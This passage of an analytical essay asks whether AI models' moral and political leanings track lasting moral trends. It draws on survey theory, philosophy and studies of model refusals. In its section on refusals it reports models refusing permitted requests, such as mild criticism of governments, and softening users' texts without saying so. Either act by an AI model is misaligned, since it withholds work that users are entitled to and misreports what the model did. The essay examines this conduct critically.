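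There is good evidence that some refusals come from company choices that have little to do with moral conviction. Grok 4 Fast at first complied with only 78% of SpeechMap's requests. After SpeechMap published this result, xAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and compliance rose to between 94% and 98%.

Danger is easiest to judge in extreme requests. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like joining a violent extremist group, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every such request. Mill's principle doesn't rule out those refusals, because personalised persuasion of this kind could be closer to the speech to the mob than to the newspaper article. Whether it is depends on how persuasive models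 are and who uses them.

Models can also refuse requests out of caution even when they correctly judge how dangerous the content is. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that three models correctly labelled mild political criticism as unlikely to mobilise anyone, yet models refused requests for some of it. This finding is provisional, because the models labelled the criticism in Chinese but received the requests in English.

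Refusals that clearly express a moral view are much harder to find. A model's explanation doesn't establish that its refusal expresses one, as Claude's inconsistent rule about political leaders shows. Researchers could ask models the General Social Survey's questions about speakers, then request jokes about different groups that are equally offensive and equally harmless. A model that would ban a racist's book from the library and also refused only the jokes about minorities would probably hold the view that has spread among young liberals. The trend since 1976 wouldn't support that view, because tolerance of racist speech has ended up about where it started. A defender of the view could cite the decline since the early 2000s, but that trend is much shorter and followed a rise and then several years of stability.

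Refusals to criticise a government are easier to assess. Liberal democracies have moved decisively toward permitting such criticism, so these refusals go against one of the clearest trends in the law, whatever the reason for them.

### Is declining to write censorship?

A developer can reply that refusing to write something is not censorship. A censor stops people from speaking and punishes those who disobey, but a user can respond to a model's refusal by writing the text himself or asking a different model. Printers and ghostwriters turn down work they dislike, and forcing them to accept it would violate their freedom. In 1974, the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Future of Free Speech uses international human rights standards as its benchmark but acknowledges in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*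 that they don't directly bind private companies.

This reply is correct about rights. A company that declines to write a racist joke has not violated anyone's freedom of speech, and a law forcing it to write one would raise the same problem as Florida's law. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a poll by a free-speech group, found that most Americans want legislators to protect free speech when writing AI laws.

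But Mill's arguments for free expression are mostly about what listeners lose, and they can lose it without anyone breaking the law. He also feared social pressure more than many kinds of government oppression, partly because it leaves people fewer ways to escape. More than a billion people now use AI, and a few companies supply most of the models. The Oversight Board points out that one model may power a chatbot, a bank's customer service and an independent developer's writing app, so its restrictions can spread to products whose users have never heard of the model. If the leading models all declined to write the case for an unpopular reform, fewer people would write it well and fewer would hear it, which is one of the effects of censorship, even if no one intended it.

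The effect is weaker when people can easily go elsewhere, as they often can at present. Mistral 3 Large, which anyone can download, complied with 98% of SpeechMap's requests, so no company has anything like the power that a seventeenth-century licenser had over every press in the country. The danger is greater when several leading models refuse the same thing, as many of them did with criticism of repressive governments. It is also greater when a model softens a text instead of openly refusing, because the user may not notice and so may not try another model. For example, someone might print a protest flyer without realizing that the model had made its language milder.

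## Telling lasting moral change from the opinions of a class or a decade

On many issues, graduates lean the same way as language models. Huemer's account of moral progress gives a reason not to conclude too quickly that these opinions belong to a social class and have little to do with moral history.

### Why reformers tend to be educated

Huemer thinks people differ in how well they judge moral questions, as they differ in mathematical ability, and in how strongly emotion and culture bias them. In any period, a few people notice some of their society's moral errors. They seldom notice every error, because it is much easier to depart from one's culture a little than a lot. John Locke argued in the 1680s for tolerating other religions but refused to include atheists. Once people had accepted toleration for believers, later reformers could extend it.

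He gives two reasons why reformers tend to win. They are more rational than the people who defend existing norms, so they do better in debate. They also have more influence, because the reflectiveness that helps them see errors also helps people become authors, professors and other intellectuals, or business and political leaders. If he is right, opinions that later become widely held should often appear first among educated people, and we would expect a model that is ahead of the public to lean toward educated opinion. The invented model's close match with graduates in the worked example (a cosine of 0.99) would therefore not refute a defender who relied on this account.

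There are reasons to doubt that educated opinion is a reliable guide to lasting moral change. Educated people often benefit from existing arrangements and so have a motive to defend them. Intellectuals also question norms in every direction, and we mostly remember the ones whose causes succeeded. Studying only the educated abolitionists would make intellectuals seem far ahead of their time, but other educated people admired Stalin. Huemer doesn't trust educated opinion in general either. In *Progressive Myths* (2024), he argues that many progressive intellectuals believe false factual claims because the claims support their ideology.

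To tell whether an opinion will spread, we therefore need evidence about the opinion itself or about what happened to it later, beyond the fact that graduates hold it.

### How argument advantage works

Strimling's group predicts moral change using a theory that divides the arguments for an opinion into two types. *Individualizing* arguments concern harm, fairness and liberty, which affect individuals anywhere. *Binding* arguments concern loyalty, authority and purity, which hold a group together. An opinion's argument advantage depends only on the individualizing arguments for and against it.

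The researchers measure this advantage with a survey. Each participant answers a moral question yes or no, picks the arguments that support that answer, and then picks those someone on the other side would use. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) gives an example that counts violence separately from other harm. A participant thinks that harm and fairness support "yes", liberty supports "no", and violence supports neither. The score for "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. The opinion's argument advantage is the average score across all participants, which can range from −1 to +1.

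People don't seem to simply credit their own side with the better arguments, which would make the scores useless. Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between scores based on liberals' answers and scores based on conservatives'. In the global study, Strimling and colleagues used ratings from 965 people in the United States and Greece, and the two countries' scores were nearly identical.

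The theory then divides the population into two simplified groups. Only individualizing arguments persuade liberals, while both types persuade conservatives equally well. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, *q* the liberal share of the population, and *m* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c* the share of the whole population that holds it. In each step, a person has a probability *d* of hearing someone else's argument. If it supports the opposite opinion, it changes the hearer's mind with probability *s*, except that liberals leave the advantaged opinion with the lower probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. The changes in one step are

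Δ*l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*m* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *m*)]

Δ*c* = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

Suppose there are 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group holds the advantaged opinion. In each step, a tenth of each group hears an argument, *a* is 0.4, and for simplicity *s* is 1. Among the 100 liberals who hear an argument, 25 opponents hear the supporting side and switch, while 25 supporters hear the opposing side and only 15 switch, so the opinion gains 10 liberals. Among conservatives, 25 switch each way, so the totals stay the same. In the next step, slightly more than half the arguments in circulation favor the advantaged opinion, so conservatives begin to drift toward it too.

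Conservatives therefore shift their views only because they sometimes talk to liberals. If the two groups stopped talking, nothing would push conservative opinion in either direction. That may help explain why opinion on abortion in the United States has moved so little since it became a test of party loyalty.

### How well argument advantage predicts change

Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *The Connection Between Moral Positions and Moral Arguments Drives Opinion Change*, tested the theory on 44 years of American polls. As the theory predicts, positions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness gained ground among both liberals and conservatives, and the best-supported ones gained fastest.

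Strimling and colleagues found a worldwide correlation of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.83) between argument advantage and the rate of change across their 33 issues. The correlation calculated from their published figures is about 0.9 for the 16 issues that concern sex, marriage, abortion or gender roles, but only about 0.1 for the other 17, which include lying, euthanasia, protest, obedience at work and immigrants' rights. Leaving out immigrants' rights, the theory's best-known failure, raises the second correlation to about 0.3. This division of the issues is crude, and the researchers did not plan it, but it suggests that argument advantage explains the worldwide change in sexual and family norms very well and explains little about the direction of other moral opinions.

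Predicting changes in opinion is a harder test than explaining past ones. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published predictions for 102 opinions before the General Social Survey released its next results. The survey, which the pandemic delayed until 2021, covered 60 of those opinions.

| Method | Direction right, all 60 items | Direction right, without 14 items tied to political shocks |
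|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 68% | 76% |
| Projecting past trends | 60% | 61% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The difference between 68% and 60% is about five items. The two methods predicted the size of the changes equally well over all 60 items, and both did slightly better than predicting no change. The theory is probably more useful over longer periods. When the researchers "forecast" 2018 from data up to 2010, argument advantage gave an average squared error of 19.9, against 27.8 for projecting trends and 44.9 for predicting no change. But they did this in retrospect, and the argument ratings probably dated from after 2010.

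The theory's worst errors were on questions about whether people who advocate military rule should be free to speak. Opinion on those questions had typically moved by about 11 percentage points, and the theory's predictions were off by about 13. Since predicting no change would have been more accurate, the theory must have predicted change in the wrong direction. Most likely it predicted more tolerance, because liberty is an argument for letting people speak. Strimling and colleagues attribute the errors to the protests over the murder of George Floyd in summer 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol, which a theory of gradual change could not predict. The attack happened during the interview period, which ran from December 2020 to May 2021. They therefore also reported the results without 14 items on militarist speech, racist speech, police violence and the treatment of black Americans.

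The explanation is plausible for militarist speech but less so for racist speech. Graduates had been growing less tolerant of racist speakers since the early 2000s, so the decline had evidently begun before the protests. Projecting the past trend also predicted the 2021 answers better than either argument advantage or an assumption of no change. A better explanation may be that more people came to see racist speech as a harm in itself. That would change the balance of arguments, which the theory assumes stays fixed. The researchers also chose which items to leave out after seeing the results, so 68% is the fairer measure of their success. Some of the error may come from the survey itself, because it moved online and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%.

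Argument advantage also predicts who holds an opinion. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 35 policies in the General Social Survey, such as legal abortion and removing books about homosexuality from libraries. Policies with a larger advantage had gained more support over time (a correlation of 0.79). They were also more popular among people who did well on a ten-word vocabulary test, even after the researchers controlled for education, income and other characteristics (0.85).

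This gives Huemer's account some support, because the opinions that spread are also the ones verbally able people tend to hold. But verbal ability made a large difference mainly among liberals. Among conservatives, it made almost no difference to support for legal abortion. Verbal ability seems to help people find the opinions that fit the values they already have. Eriksson and colleagues also leave open whether the theory works for economic policies, where history gives the least support to the models' lean.

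### Three tests based on what happens to an opinion

Three further tests use the record of support for an opinion instead of its arguments:

- Does support grow among non-graduates as well as graduates?
- Does it grow in many countries?
- Does the growth last for decades?

Looking at non-graduates matters because a national average can rise without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates support a position throughout. If graduates go from 15% to 38% of the population, as they roughly did among American adults between the mid-1970s and the early 2020s, national support rises from 44.5% to 51.4%. This increase is about 0.06 log-odds per decade, which is too small to explain the rise in acceptance of homosexuality but could account for a good part of a slow trend.

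Tolerance of communist and atheist speakers in the United States passes this test, since non-graduates have been catching up with graduates. Comparing countries helps rule out changes that come from one country's party politics. Requiring decades of growth helps rule out short-lived moods, but it also excludes every recent reform. When British acceptance of same-sex relations fell in the 1980s, a cautious observer would have dismissed that acceptance as a fashion that had ended.

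### Eugenics and prohibition

Many educated reformers of the early twentieth century backed causes that most people now regard as mistakes. Irving Fisher of Yale, one of the most respected economists of his time, campaigned for eugenics and the prohibition of alcohol.

Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. University presidents, biologists, doctors and many progressive politicians supported them. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty American states eventually did the same. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. American authorities sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them in institutions for people with mental illness or intellectual disabilities.

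Someone who applied the three tests in 1937 would probably have concluded that eugenics was a lasting reform. Support had spread well beyond graduates, and a *Fortune* poll that year found that about two-thirds of Americans favored sterilizing "mental defectives". Germany, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and two Canadian provinces had sterilization laws. The movement was also several decades old and still growing. It lost respectability after the Second World War, partly because of Nazi crimes, but Sweden and some American states kept sterilizing people under such laws into the 1970s.

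Argument advantage might have been a better warning, because compulsory sterilisation injures people and takes away their freedom. But eugenicists also appealed to harm. They claimed to prevent the birth of children who would suffer, and the Supreme Court compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination. Today's raters would probably think the stronger arguments from harm and liberty favour the victims. Raters in 1927 might have given the victims' interests little weight, in which case the same survey could have favoured sterilisation. The measure depends on whose harm people count, which is what they dispute in the cases of animals and fetuses.

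The United States banned the sale of alcohol nationally from 1920 to 1933. Finland, Norway, Iceland, Russia and most Canadian provinces also tried full or partial bans and mostly gave them up within about twenty years. Yet the temperance movement had been growing for nearly a century by 1920. It had mass support among rural Protestants as well as educated reformers, so it wasn't simply the opinion of one class. The arguments for and against a ban were also more evenly balanced than they may now appear, since drink contributed to poverty and to violence against wives, while a ban restricted everyone's liberty.

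These cases show that the three tests can rule out an opinion more reliably than they can confirm one. There is little reason to think that an opinion that fails all three is a lasting trend, but one that passes may still be a long-lived mistake, even if it has grown for forty years in a dozen countries. A defender could add that both causes relied on coercion, so liberalism in Huemer's sense should have opposed them from the start. That is a reasonable moral objection, but it relies on liberal principles, not on the direction of opinion.

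### White liberals' views on race after about 2014

Pew found that the share of Democrats who saw racial discrimination as the main reason many black people can't get ahead rose from 28% in 2010 to 64% in 2017. That is about 2.2 log-odds per decade, more than three times the worldwide rate of change in acceptance of homosexuality. White liberals changed the most, especially after the 2014 protests over the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri.

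The change does poorly on the tests. It was mostly confined to one party, and only 14% of Republicans agreed in 2017. It was tied to American events, although the protests of 2020 spread abroad. Part of it has also faded. In Pew's surveys, Americans' support for the Black Lives Matter movement fell from 67% in June 2020 to 55% three months later and 52% in early 2025.

Opposition to racism is more than a fashion, because approval of interracial marriage rose for over sixty years among nearly all groups. The views that changed quickly concern how much of today's inequality discrimination causes and which movement deserves support. People who firmly believe in racial equality can disagree on both questions. Models may have learned the newer views from text written when those views were most popular, so researchers should test models on them separately from the principle of equal treatment.

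### Do models lean liberal because they weigh harm and fairness most?

If models give unusual weight to harm and fairness, they might reach the opinion those arguments favor on each issue without copying graduates' opinions. The models' opinions would then match the trend in public opinion where arguments drive it, and depart from it on issues such as immigrants' rights, where public opinion hasn't followed the arguments.

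In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that training models to be harmless and honest inevitably makes them left-leaning, because developers' guidelines emphasize avoiding harm and treating people fairly but don't mention loyalty, authority or purity. He thinks training for honesty adds to the effect because people on the far right more often reject expert findings on climate change and vaccines.

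Hagendorff's claim that models trained to avoid harm must lean left is too strong. He thinks the lean comes mainly from post-training, but the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished model before any post-training. Avoiding harm doesn't settle most political disputes, since both sides can appeal to it, as they do over abortion and rent control. A model that put harm first should also object to factory farming more than most models do.

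There is better evidence that models weigh moral concerns differently from the public. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate how wrong the acts were in 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty, and it generally grew as each company's models became more capable. Loyalty may be a special case, because scenarios such as an employee criticising his company to competitors can set loyalty against honesty, which developers deliberately train models to show. The comparison also can't show that these weights cause the models' political opinions.

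Two experiments come closer to testing cause and effect. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a moral profile that either endorsed or rejected a particular value, then had them answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social views from −10 to +10. Endorsing fairness instead of rejecting it moved the models an average of 6.5 points to the economic left and 3.9 points in the libertarian direction. Endorsing authority moved them 2.9 points to the economic right and 6.8 points in the authoritarian direction. The models have clearly learned which values go with which politics, but they were following instructions, so the result doesn't explain the opinions they express without such instructions.

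Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, intervened inside 14 open models. They compared a model's internal activity when processing one kind of moral violation with its activity for other kinds, and used the difference as a direction representing that moral concern. Adding this direction while the model answered questions strengthened the concern, and subtracting the direction weakened the concern. The interventions also shifted the models' answers on political ideology, with binding concerns linked to conservatism as they are in people. Changing the weight a model gives to moral concerns can therefore change its politics, but the study doesn't show that the weight models usually give them causes their usual political lean.

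No published study appears to have tested this hypothesis directly. Researchers could weaken a model's concern for harm and fairness, ask it about many policies, and see whether its liberal answers disappear. If the hypothesis is right, they should disappear mainly on issues where the argument advantage is large. If the answers changed just as much on issues where the arguments are balanced, or didn't change at all, imitation of educated writers would be the better explanation.

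### Sorting the issues

The table sorts opinions by their history, whether or not models hold them. An opinion counts as trend-tracking if support for it has grown for decades in many countries and among more than one class. It counts as class-specific if one group holds it much more than others and it isn't spreading, and as fashion-specific if support rose quickly and then stalled or fell. It counts as undecided if the evidence conflicts or covers too short a period. Some judgements are close, especially on immigrants' rights and the death penalty. Evidence from laws is weaker than evidence from surveys.

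| Position | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery, legal segregation and judicial torture are wrong; women should vote | Trend-tracking | Acceptance spread over generations and is now nearly universal |
| Democracy is better than dictatorship | Trend-tracking | It spread over two centuries; the recent decline is clearer in governments than in attitudes |
| Homosexuality and divorce are acceptable; women need not follow traditional roles | Trend-tracking | Decades of change in many countries, though much less in Asia and Africa on sexuality |
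| People may criticise governments and religions | Trend-tracking | Many countries have repealed restrictions over three centuries, though others keep them |
| The state should support the old, sick and unemployed | Trend-tracking | Programmes spread widely and survived changes of government; the evidence is mostly institutional |
| Cruelty to animals is wrong | Trend-tracking | Two centuries of stronger laws and some growth in concern, but few polls |
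| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | Class-specific, provisionally | Graduates are friendlier to immigration, and support for equal rights hasn't grown in the countries with data |
| The state should redistribute much more than it does | Class-specific | No lasting growth in support; the strongest supporters are probably a narrower group than graduates |
| Racist speakers should not have a platform | Class-specific | Tolerance fell sharply among graduates and hardly changed among other Americans |
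| Eating meat is wrong | Class-specific | Common among philosophers, rare among the public, and vegetarianism isn't growing in the United States |
| The Black Lives Matter movement deserves support | Fashion-specific | American support peaked in 2020 and then fell |
| Abortion and assisted dying are acceptable | Undecided | Acceptance has grown worldwide on some questions but little in the United States |
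| The death penalty is wrong | Undecided | Laws have moved toward abolition, but American opinion is close to where it was in 1966 |
| Countries should admit more immigrants | Undecided | American opinion swings back and forth, while European opinion has become friendlier |
| Transgender people should be able to change their birth certificates | Undecided | British support has fallen, but the record covers only a few years |
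| God and life after death are unlikely | Undecided | Religion has declined in many rich countries but hardly at all worldwide |

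## What a match would show about the truth of model values

If careful tests found that models agree with the long-run trend on some issues, such as homosexuality and women's roles, that would establish premise 3 for those issues. The agreement would count in favor of the models' values only if the trend exists because liberal values are true (premise 2) and models got their values in a way that preserves the trend's reliability (premise 4).

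### Rival explanations of the trend

Huemer thinks his opponents have to believe that slavery, torture and the exclusion of women from voting all lost support for unrelated reasons, which would be a large coincidence. Hopster replies in *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) that the reasons were related. Slavery was usually a racist practice, so opposition to slavery and opposition to racism strengthened each other. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Countries also influenced one another, and negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after a war that had affected most of them.

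Hopster adds that industrial societies face similar problems of cooperation and tend to solve them with similar norms. People had condemned slavery long before the nineteenth century, but abolitionists succeeded only once wage labor offered a competitive alternative, so the injustice of slavery doesn't explain when abolition succeeded.

Reasoning also plays a part in this account, but it doesn't involve intuiting moral truths. Someone who condemns dog fighting and eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference between the two or change their view of one. Hopster concedes that the demand for consistency can also narrow people's concern, since this person could stop condemning dog fighting. Consistency therefore explains why people revise their views, but it explains less well why they so often revised them in a liberal direction. The realist can still try to explain that direction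 by appealing to moral truth.

If Hopster is right that the reforms were one connected process, a model's agreement with ten of them is not ten independent pieces of evidence that its values are true.

In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) argues that the liberal direction was no accident, because most people dislike being exploited and push for better treatment when they have the power. Nomadic foragers generally stopped any man from dominating the others. Farming brought steep hierarchies back, and majorities have resisted them ever since. One group's success also encourages the next. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts known as Bett heard a public reading of the state's constitution, including its statement that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won.

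Cofnas argues that as societies grow safer, people become more sensitive to violence and empathize more readily with others. He holds that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, because empathy evolved to help people care for relatives and for those who would return the favor. A realist can answer that people perceive wrongs through empathy, whatever its origin, but Cofnas thinks the realist then has to show why an emotion with that origin would be accurate. He concludes only that convergence on liberal values doesn't by itself support either side.

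This explanation fits one of the main exceptions to the trend better than Huemer's does. Immigrants who can't vote have little power to demand equal rights, and support for those rights has not grown. It explains support for gay rights less well, because gay people were never numerous enough to outvote anyone, so it has to rely mostly on empathy there. If Cofnas is right, a match would show that a model's values suit most people. That is a good reason to want those values in a product that a billion people use, but it isn't evidence that they are objectively correct.

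Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts most of this history but says it undermines only the kind of realism Huemer defends, on which moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants. Arvan prefers an older view, on which moral truths are truths about what people must do to achieve their own ends over the long run. The philosopher David Gauthier argued, for example, that rational people can expect others to accept only terms of cooperation that treat everyone fairly. If morality consists of such terms, self-interest does track moral truth, and the spread of liberalism is some evidence for it.

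This reply has serious drawbacks. Arvan admits that some kings and slaveholders benefit from oppression all their lives, which leaves it unclear whether morality applies to them. His theory also seems to offer little protection to animals, since they can neither bargain nor rebel. Many people who defend a model's values would want to say that slavery wronged the slave even when it benefited the owner.

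Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, grants that moral progress is real and turns it against Huemer's view that moral facts cause nothing and that people know them by intuition. Rapid progress shows that social learning, group loyalty, bias and other contingent influences shape moral attitudes. Leffler then poses a dilemma:

- If these influences have no connection with the moral facts, they have almost certainly led people away from the truth.
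- If there is a connection, realists have to explain it. An explanation that relies on facts with no effects is more complicated and less illuminating than an ordinary social one, such as that trade makes people think better of foreigners and so promotes peace.

Huemer answers that mathematical facts don't cause anything either, yet people know many of them. That is a fair reply to the claim that such knowledge is impossible, but it doesn't show that a historian needs moral facts to explain abolition. A defender of model values can avoid this problem more easily, because premise 2 requires liberal values to be true but doesn't require Huemer's theory of what moral truth is. Leffler's argument is compatible with moral facts that belong to the natural world and have effects, in which case the badness of slavery might have helped to cause its abolition.

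### Wealth as the common cause

The economist Robin Hanson offers the simplest rival explanation in *Testing Moral Progress*. National values differ along two main dimensions, one of which is closely related to national wealth. Richer countries score higher on it, countries move up it as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in values. Hanson thinks wealth is mostly the cause and explains many of the changes Huemer attributes to moral insight.

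Huemer's objection that rich aristocrats were not liberal does little to weaken this proposal, which is about the wealth of whole societies. Within a country, richer people don't hold these values more than others. Hanson points to similar patterns elsewhere, such as in medical spending, which takes up a larger share of income in richer societies but a smaller share for richer individuals. He also doesn't think he needs to show that such a response to wealth helps anyone reproduce today.

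He tests the idea of moral learning against three predictions:

1. Beliefs should change fastest when people gain information fastest.
2. Societies that know of each other's views should learn from each other, so learning can't explain much of the difference between countries at any one time.
3. Beliefs should move unpredictably. A rational person who could foresee turning against slavery would turn against it now, so a steady trend is a sign that something other than rational learning is at work.

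The second prediction is the most damaging to Huemer, because countries have moved so far apart on sexuality and obedience. The first arguably favors him, since the last two centuries brought mass literacy and cheap print. The third assumes ideal reasoners, but Huemer thinks culture holds nearly everyone back, which would make change slow and steady even if reformers had found the truth.

Wealth can't explain everything either. Incomes in Canada and Hong Kong doubled over the same twenty years, but acceptance of homosexuality rose much more in Canada. A realist can also accept that wealth drives the trend and say that it helps people see moral questions more clearly by giving them schooling, safety and time to think. Wealth also pays for telescopes, and that is no reason to doubt astronomy. But this reply shows only that the wealth explanation is compatible with realism. A realist who makes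 it gives up Huemer's claim that realism is the best explanation of the trend.

The trend still modestly supports liberal values for someone who already finds realism plausible, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people might well come to agree about ethics, but that the way things are would not explain their agreement, whereas in science it can. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, concludes that realists need a detailed history showing that people changed their minds for good reasons. Premise 4 raises a similar problem about models.

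### What a model can inherit from its text

Huemer says he knows that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because he trusts his society's experts, although he couldn't explain how anyone worked it out. In most societies, trusting the experts would have misled him. An ancient Egyptian, for example, might have told him that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* concludes that what matters is whether this culture reached this belief by a reliable method, not whether cultures in general are reliable. Modern science is a reliable method. In the same way, a person can know that slavery is wrong by trusting a culture that learned it through generations of reform.

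People can check science by whether its predictions come true, but they can judge a process of moral reform only by using moral beliefs. Still, if the comparison between science and moral reform works for people, it could work for models. A child can learn at school that slavery is wrong without retracing the abolitionists' arguments, and pretraining gives a model the same conclusion along with many of those arguments.

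Learning from text passes on errors as readily as truths. The historical models described at the beginning absorbed their periods' prejudices by the same method that gives current models their opposition to slavery. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, the larger Polish model responded to the headline about "the Jewish question in Galicia" in the style of a population study, writing of 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, giving a figure of 82,000 for the whole province. The model had learned the style of an expert report without the counting that makes one reliable. Current models make far fewer mistakes of that kind, but a confident moral mistake can't be checked against a census.

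A model's values are therefore more reliable on some issues than on others. It learns to oppose slavery from text that reflects a long argument with a settled outcome. It may also learn a view from text written in the summer of 2020 that faded within months, and pretraining itself does not distinguish between the two.

### Whether post-training breaks the chain

A model can learn from a company that chooses what to teach it in post-training, just as pupils learn from teachers who choose what they read. Whether the model gains moral knowledge depends on why the company prefers an answer. If its staff reward condemnation of slavery because they know that slavery is wrong, they pass on that knowledge. But if they would have rewarded the opposite answer to please customers or keep a government contract, the model is right only by luck, like the person whose moral conviction came from a hypnotist's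 whim.

Training can also move a model for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Assert, don't describe* trained a small Llama model, with about a billion parameters, on pairs of passages about animal welfare that differed in one feature of the writing. Nine of the ten features made a significant difference to how the model later reasoned about animals. Passages that asserted a position moved the model toward it, while hedged wording and concrete sensory description moved it away. A careful description of a cage is often better evidence about a hen's life than a slogan, so the model apparently responded more to confident wording than to evidence. Larger models may learn differently.

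A defender's best reply is that post-training often strengthens a view already present in the base model. The base version of OLMo 3 leaned in the same directions as the finished model, so its developers' motives can't fully explain its values. On issues where a base model and its finished version agree, the link between moral history and the model's values is probably about as reliable as it is for an ordinary reader of the same text.

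### Why agreement is not independent evidence

Even if a model's view that slavery is wrong counts as knowledge, it may give people no new reason to hold that view. A student who reads the Earth's age in a textbook knows it, but the student's agreement with the book isn't a second measurement. Models learn from text that people wrote late in the liberal trend, so the text is a common cause of the models' views and the reader's confidence in those views.

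Probability theory makes this precise. Let *H* be the claim that a liberal value is true, *T* the trend together with the text that records it, and *M* the model's agreement. Then

P(*H* | *T*, *M*) / P(not-*H* | *T*, *M*) = [P(*H* | *T*) / P(not-*H* | *T*)] × [P(*M* | *T*, *H*) / P(*M* | *T*, not-*H*)]

The last fraction measures how much the model's agreement adds. If the model would have learned the value from that text whether or not the value is true, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If the model agrees in 99% of cases where the value is true and 90% of cases where it is false, the fraction is 1.1, so the odds rise by only 10%. Asking several companies' models doesn't help much, because they learned from much of the same text.

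### Testing models that stop before the change

A model that reached a later-accepted view from earlier text alone would be better evidence. Luo and colleagues list several candidates, including TimeCapsuleLLM with a cutoff of 1875, GPT-1900, their own TypewriterLM with a cutoff of 1913, and talkie. All of these models were worse at predicting text from after their cutoffs, needing 19% to 42% more bits per byte. We would expect this if little later text had leaked into their training data, though it doesn't rule out small leaks.

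Researchers could ask each model about reforms that most people still rejected at its training cutoff. They would have to include causes that later failed, such as prohibition and eugenics, because a model that favored every reform would seem to predict moral progress if the list included only successes. A model would also have to do more than repeat an argument from its training text. John Stuart Mill published a case for women's equality in 1869, so the training text of a model with a cutoff of 1875 may include it. That model would have to favor Mill's case after weighing it against the more common view.

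So far, talkie's old-fashioned answers suggest that models mostly reproduce their period. But Yakura and colleagues sampled each answer repeatedly and gave priority to the most common verdict, so occasional reformist answers would not have appeared. They also asked for a verdict and a short reason rather than an extended argument. Huemer's account implies that researchers should look for small steps, since even his reformers rarely get far ahead of their culture. Researchers could more reasonably expect a model from 1875 to favor votes for women than to favor same-sex marriage.

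A match would show that the later view has support beyond the habits of the people who now hold it, which is a good answer to the critic who calls it a cultural accident. It would not settle the matter in Huemer's favor, because a model might reach the later view by applying its period's own principles consistently, as Hopster says human reformers did.

Yakura and colleagues also suggest extending one 1930 model toward 1950 in two versions, one of which would have the Second World War left out of its training text. They want to study how people respond to the two versions, but the pair could also help test Hopster's claim that the war taught people liberal values. If only the version trained on text about the war became more liberal, that would support his claim. Nearly all text from the period mentions the war, so researchers would have to construct much of the alternative record, and their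 own assumptions could easily shape the result.

### Circularity in calling the direction progress

People usually approve of the values they grew up with, so almost any long trend looks like progress to those at the end of it. If history had moved toward strict hierarchy, a model trained on the resulting text would probably have favored hierarchy. A match between a model's values and the actual trend therefore can't show that the trend was good. Huemer himself rejects defending the trend on the grounds that people now approve of it.

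His best reply is that even an observer with no moral views could see that many attitudes moved toward one coherent outlook and ask why, so the argument doesn't start from approval of that outlook. This answers the simplest version of the charge, but coherent illiberal outlooks also exist, and the people who find liberalism the more plausible starting point are mostly liberals.

Adultery shows how the circularity can return. Huemer treats softer attitudes to it as liberalisation, since some traditional religious law prescribed death for adulterers, whereas people now regard adultery as grounds for divorce. In recent surveys, however, acceptance of adultery has fallen or stayed the same. A defender of the theory could call this trend liberal too, because deceiving a spouse shows little respect for the spouse's dignity. If both directions count as liberal, no change in attitudes to adultery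 could count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this by deciding which direction counts as liberal before they see the data, as Strimling's group did by having people rate the arguments for each position.

### Positions that go further than the trend

On some issues, such as the death penalty and assisted dying, models are far ahead of the public. Even where a trend is clear, its direction doesn't show how far it ought to go. People once hanged thieves and now mostly don't, and that history supports milder punishment without showing whether a just society would have any prisons. A reform can also go too far, as Prohibition did.

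Huemer's theory gives only weak support to a realist who argues that every successful reformer once looked extreme, so a model that is ahead of its time may be right. The theory implies that some people who depart from their culture understand morality better than others, but not that any particular departure is correct. Huemer claims to know that current practices are better than past ones, but admits that we may not know exactly how we ought to act. History supports a model's rejection of an abandoned practice much more strongly than it supports the model's view of what should come next.

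Concern for foreigners is a good example. Huemer regards the preference for one's compatriots as a bias that is weakening, so he might welcome a model that gave foreigners' interests equal weight. But the bias has not weakened nearly that much. Cofnas notes that no mainstream politician proposes sharing a country's resources with the whole world according to need, and that 57% of likely American voters said in 2017 that their government spent too much on foreign aid. The model might be right, but its defender would have to argue for equal concern directly.

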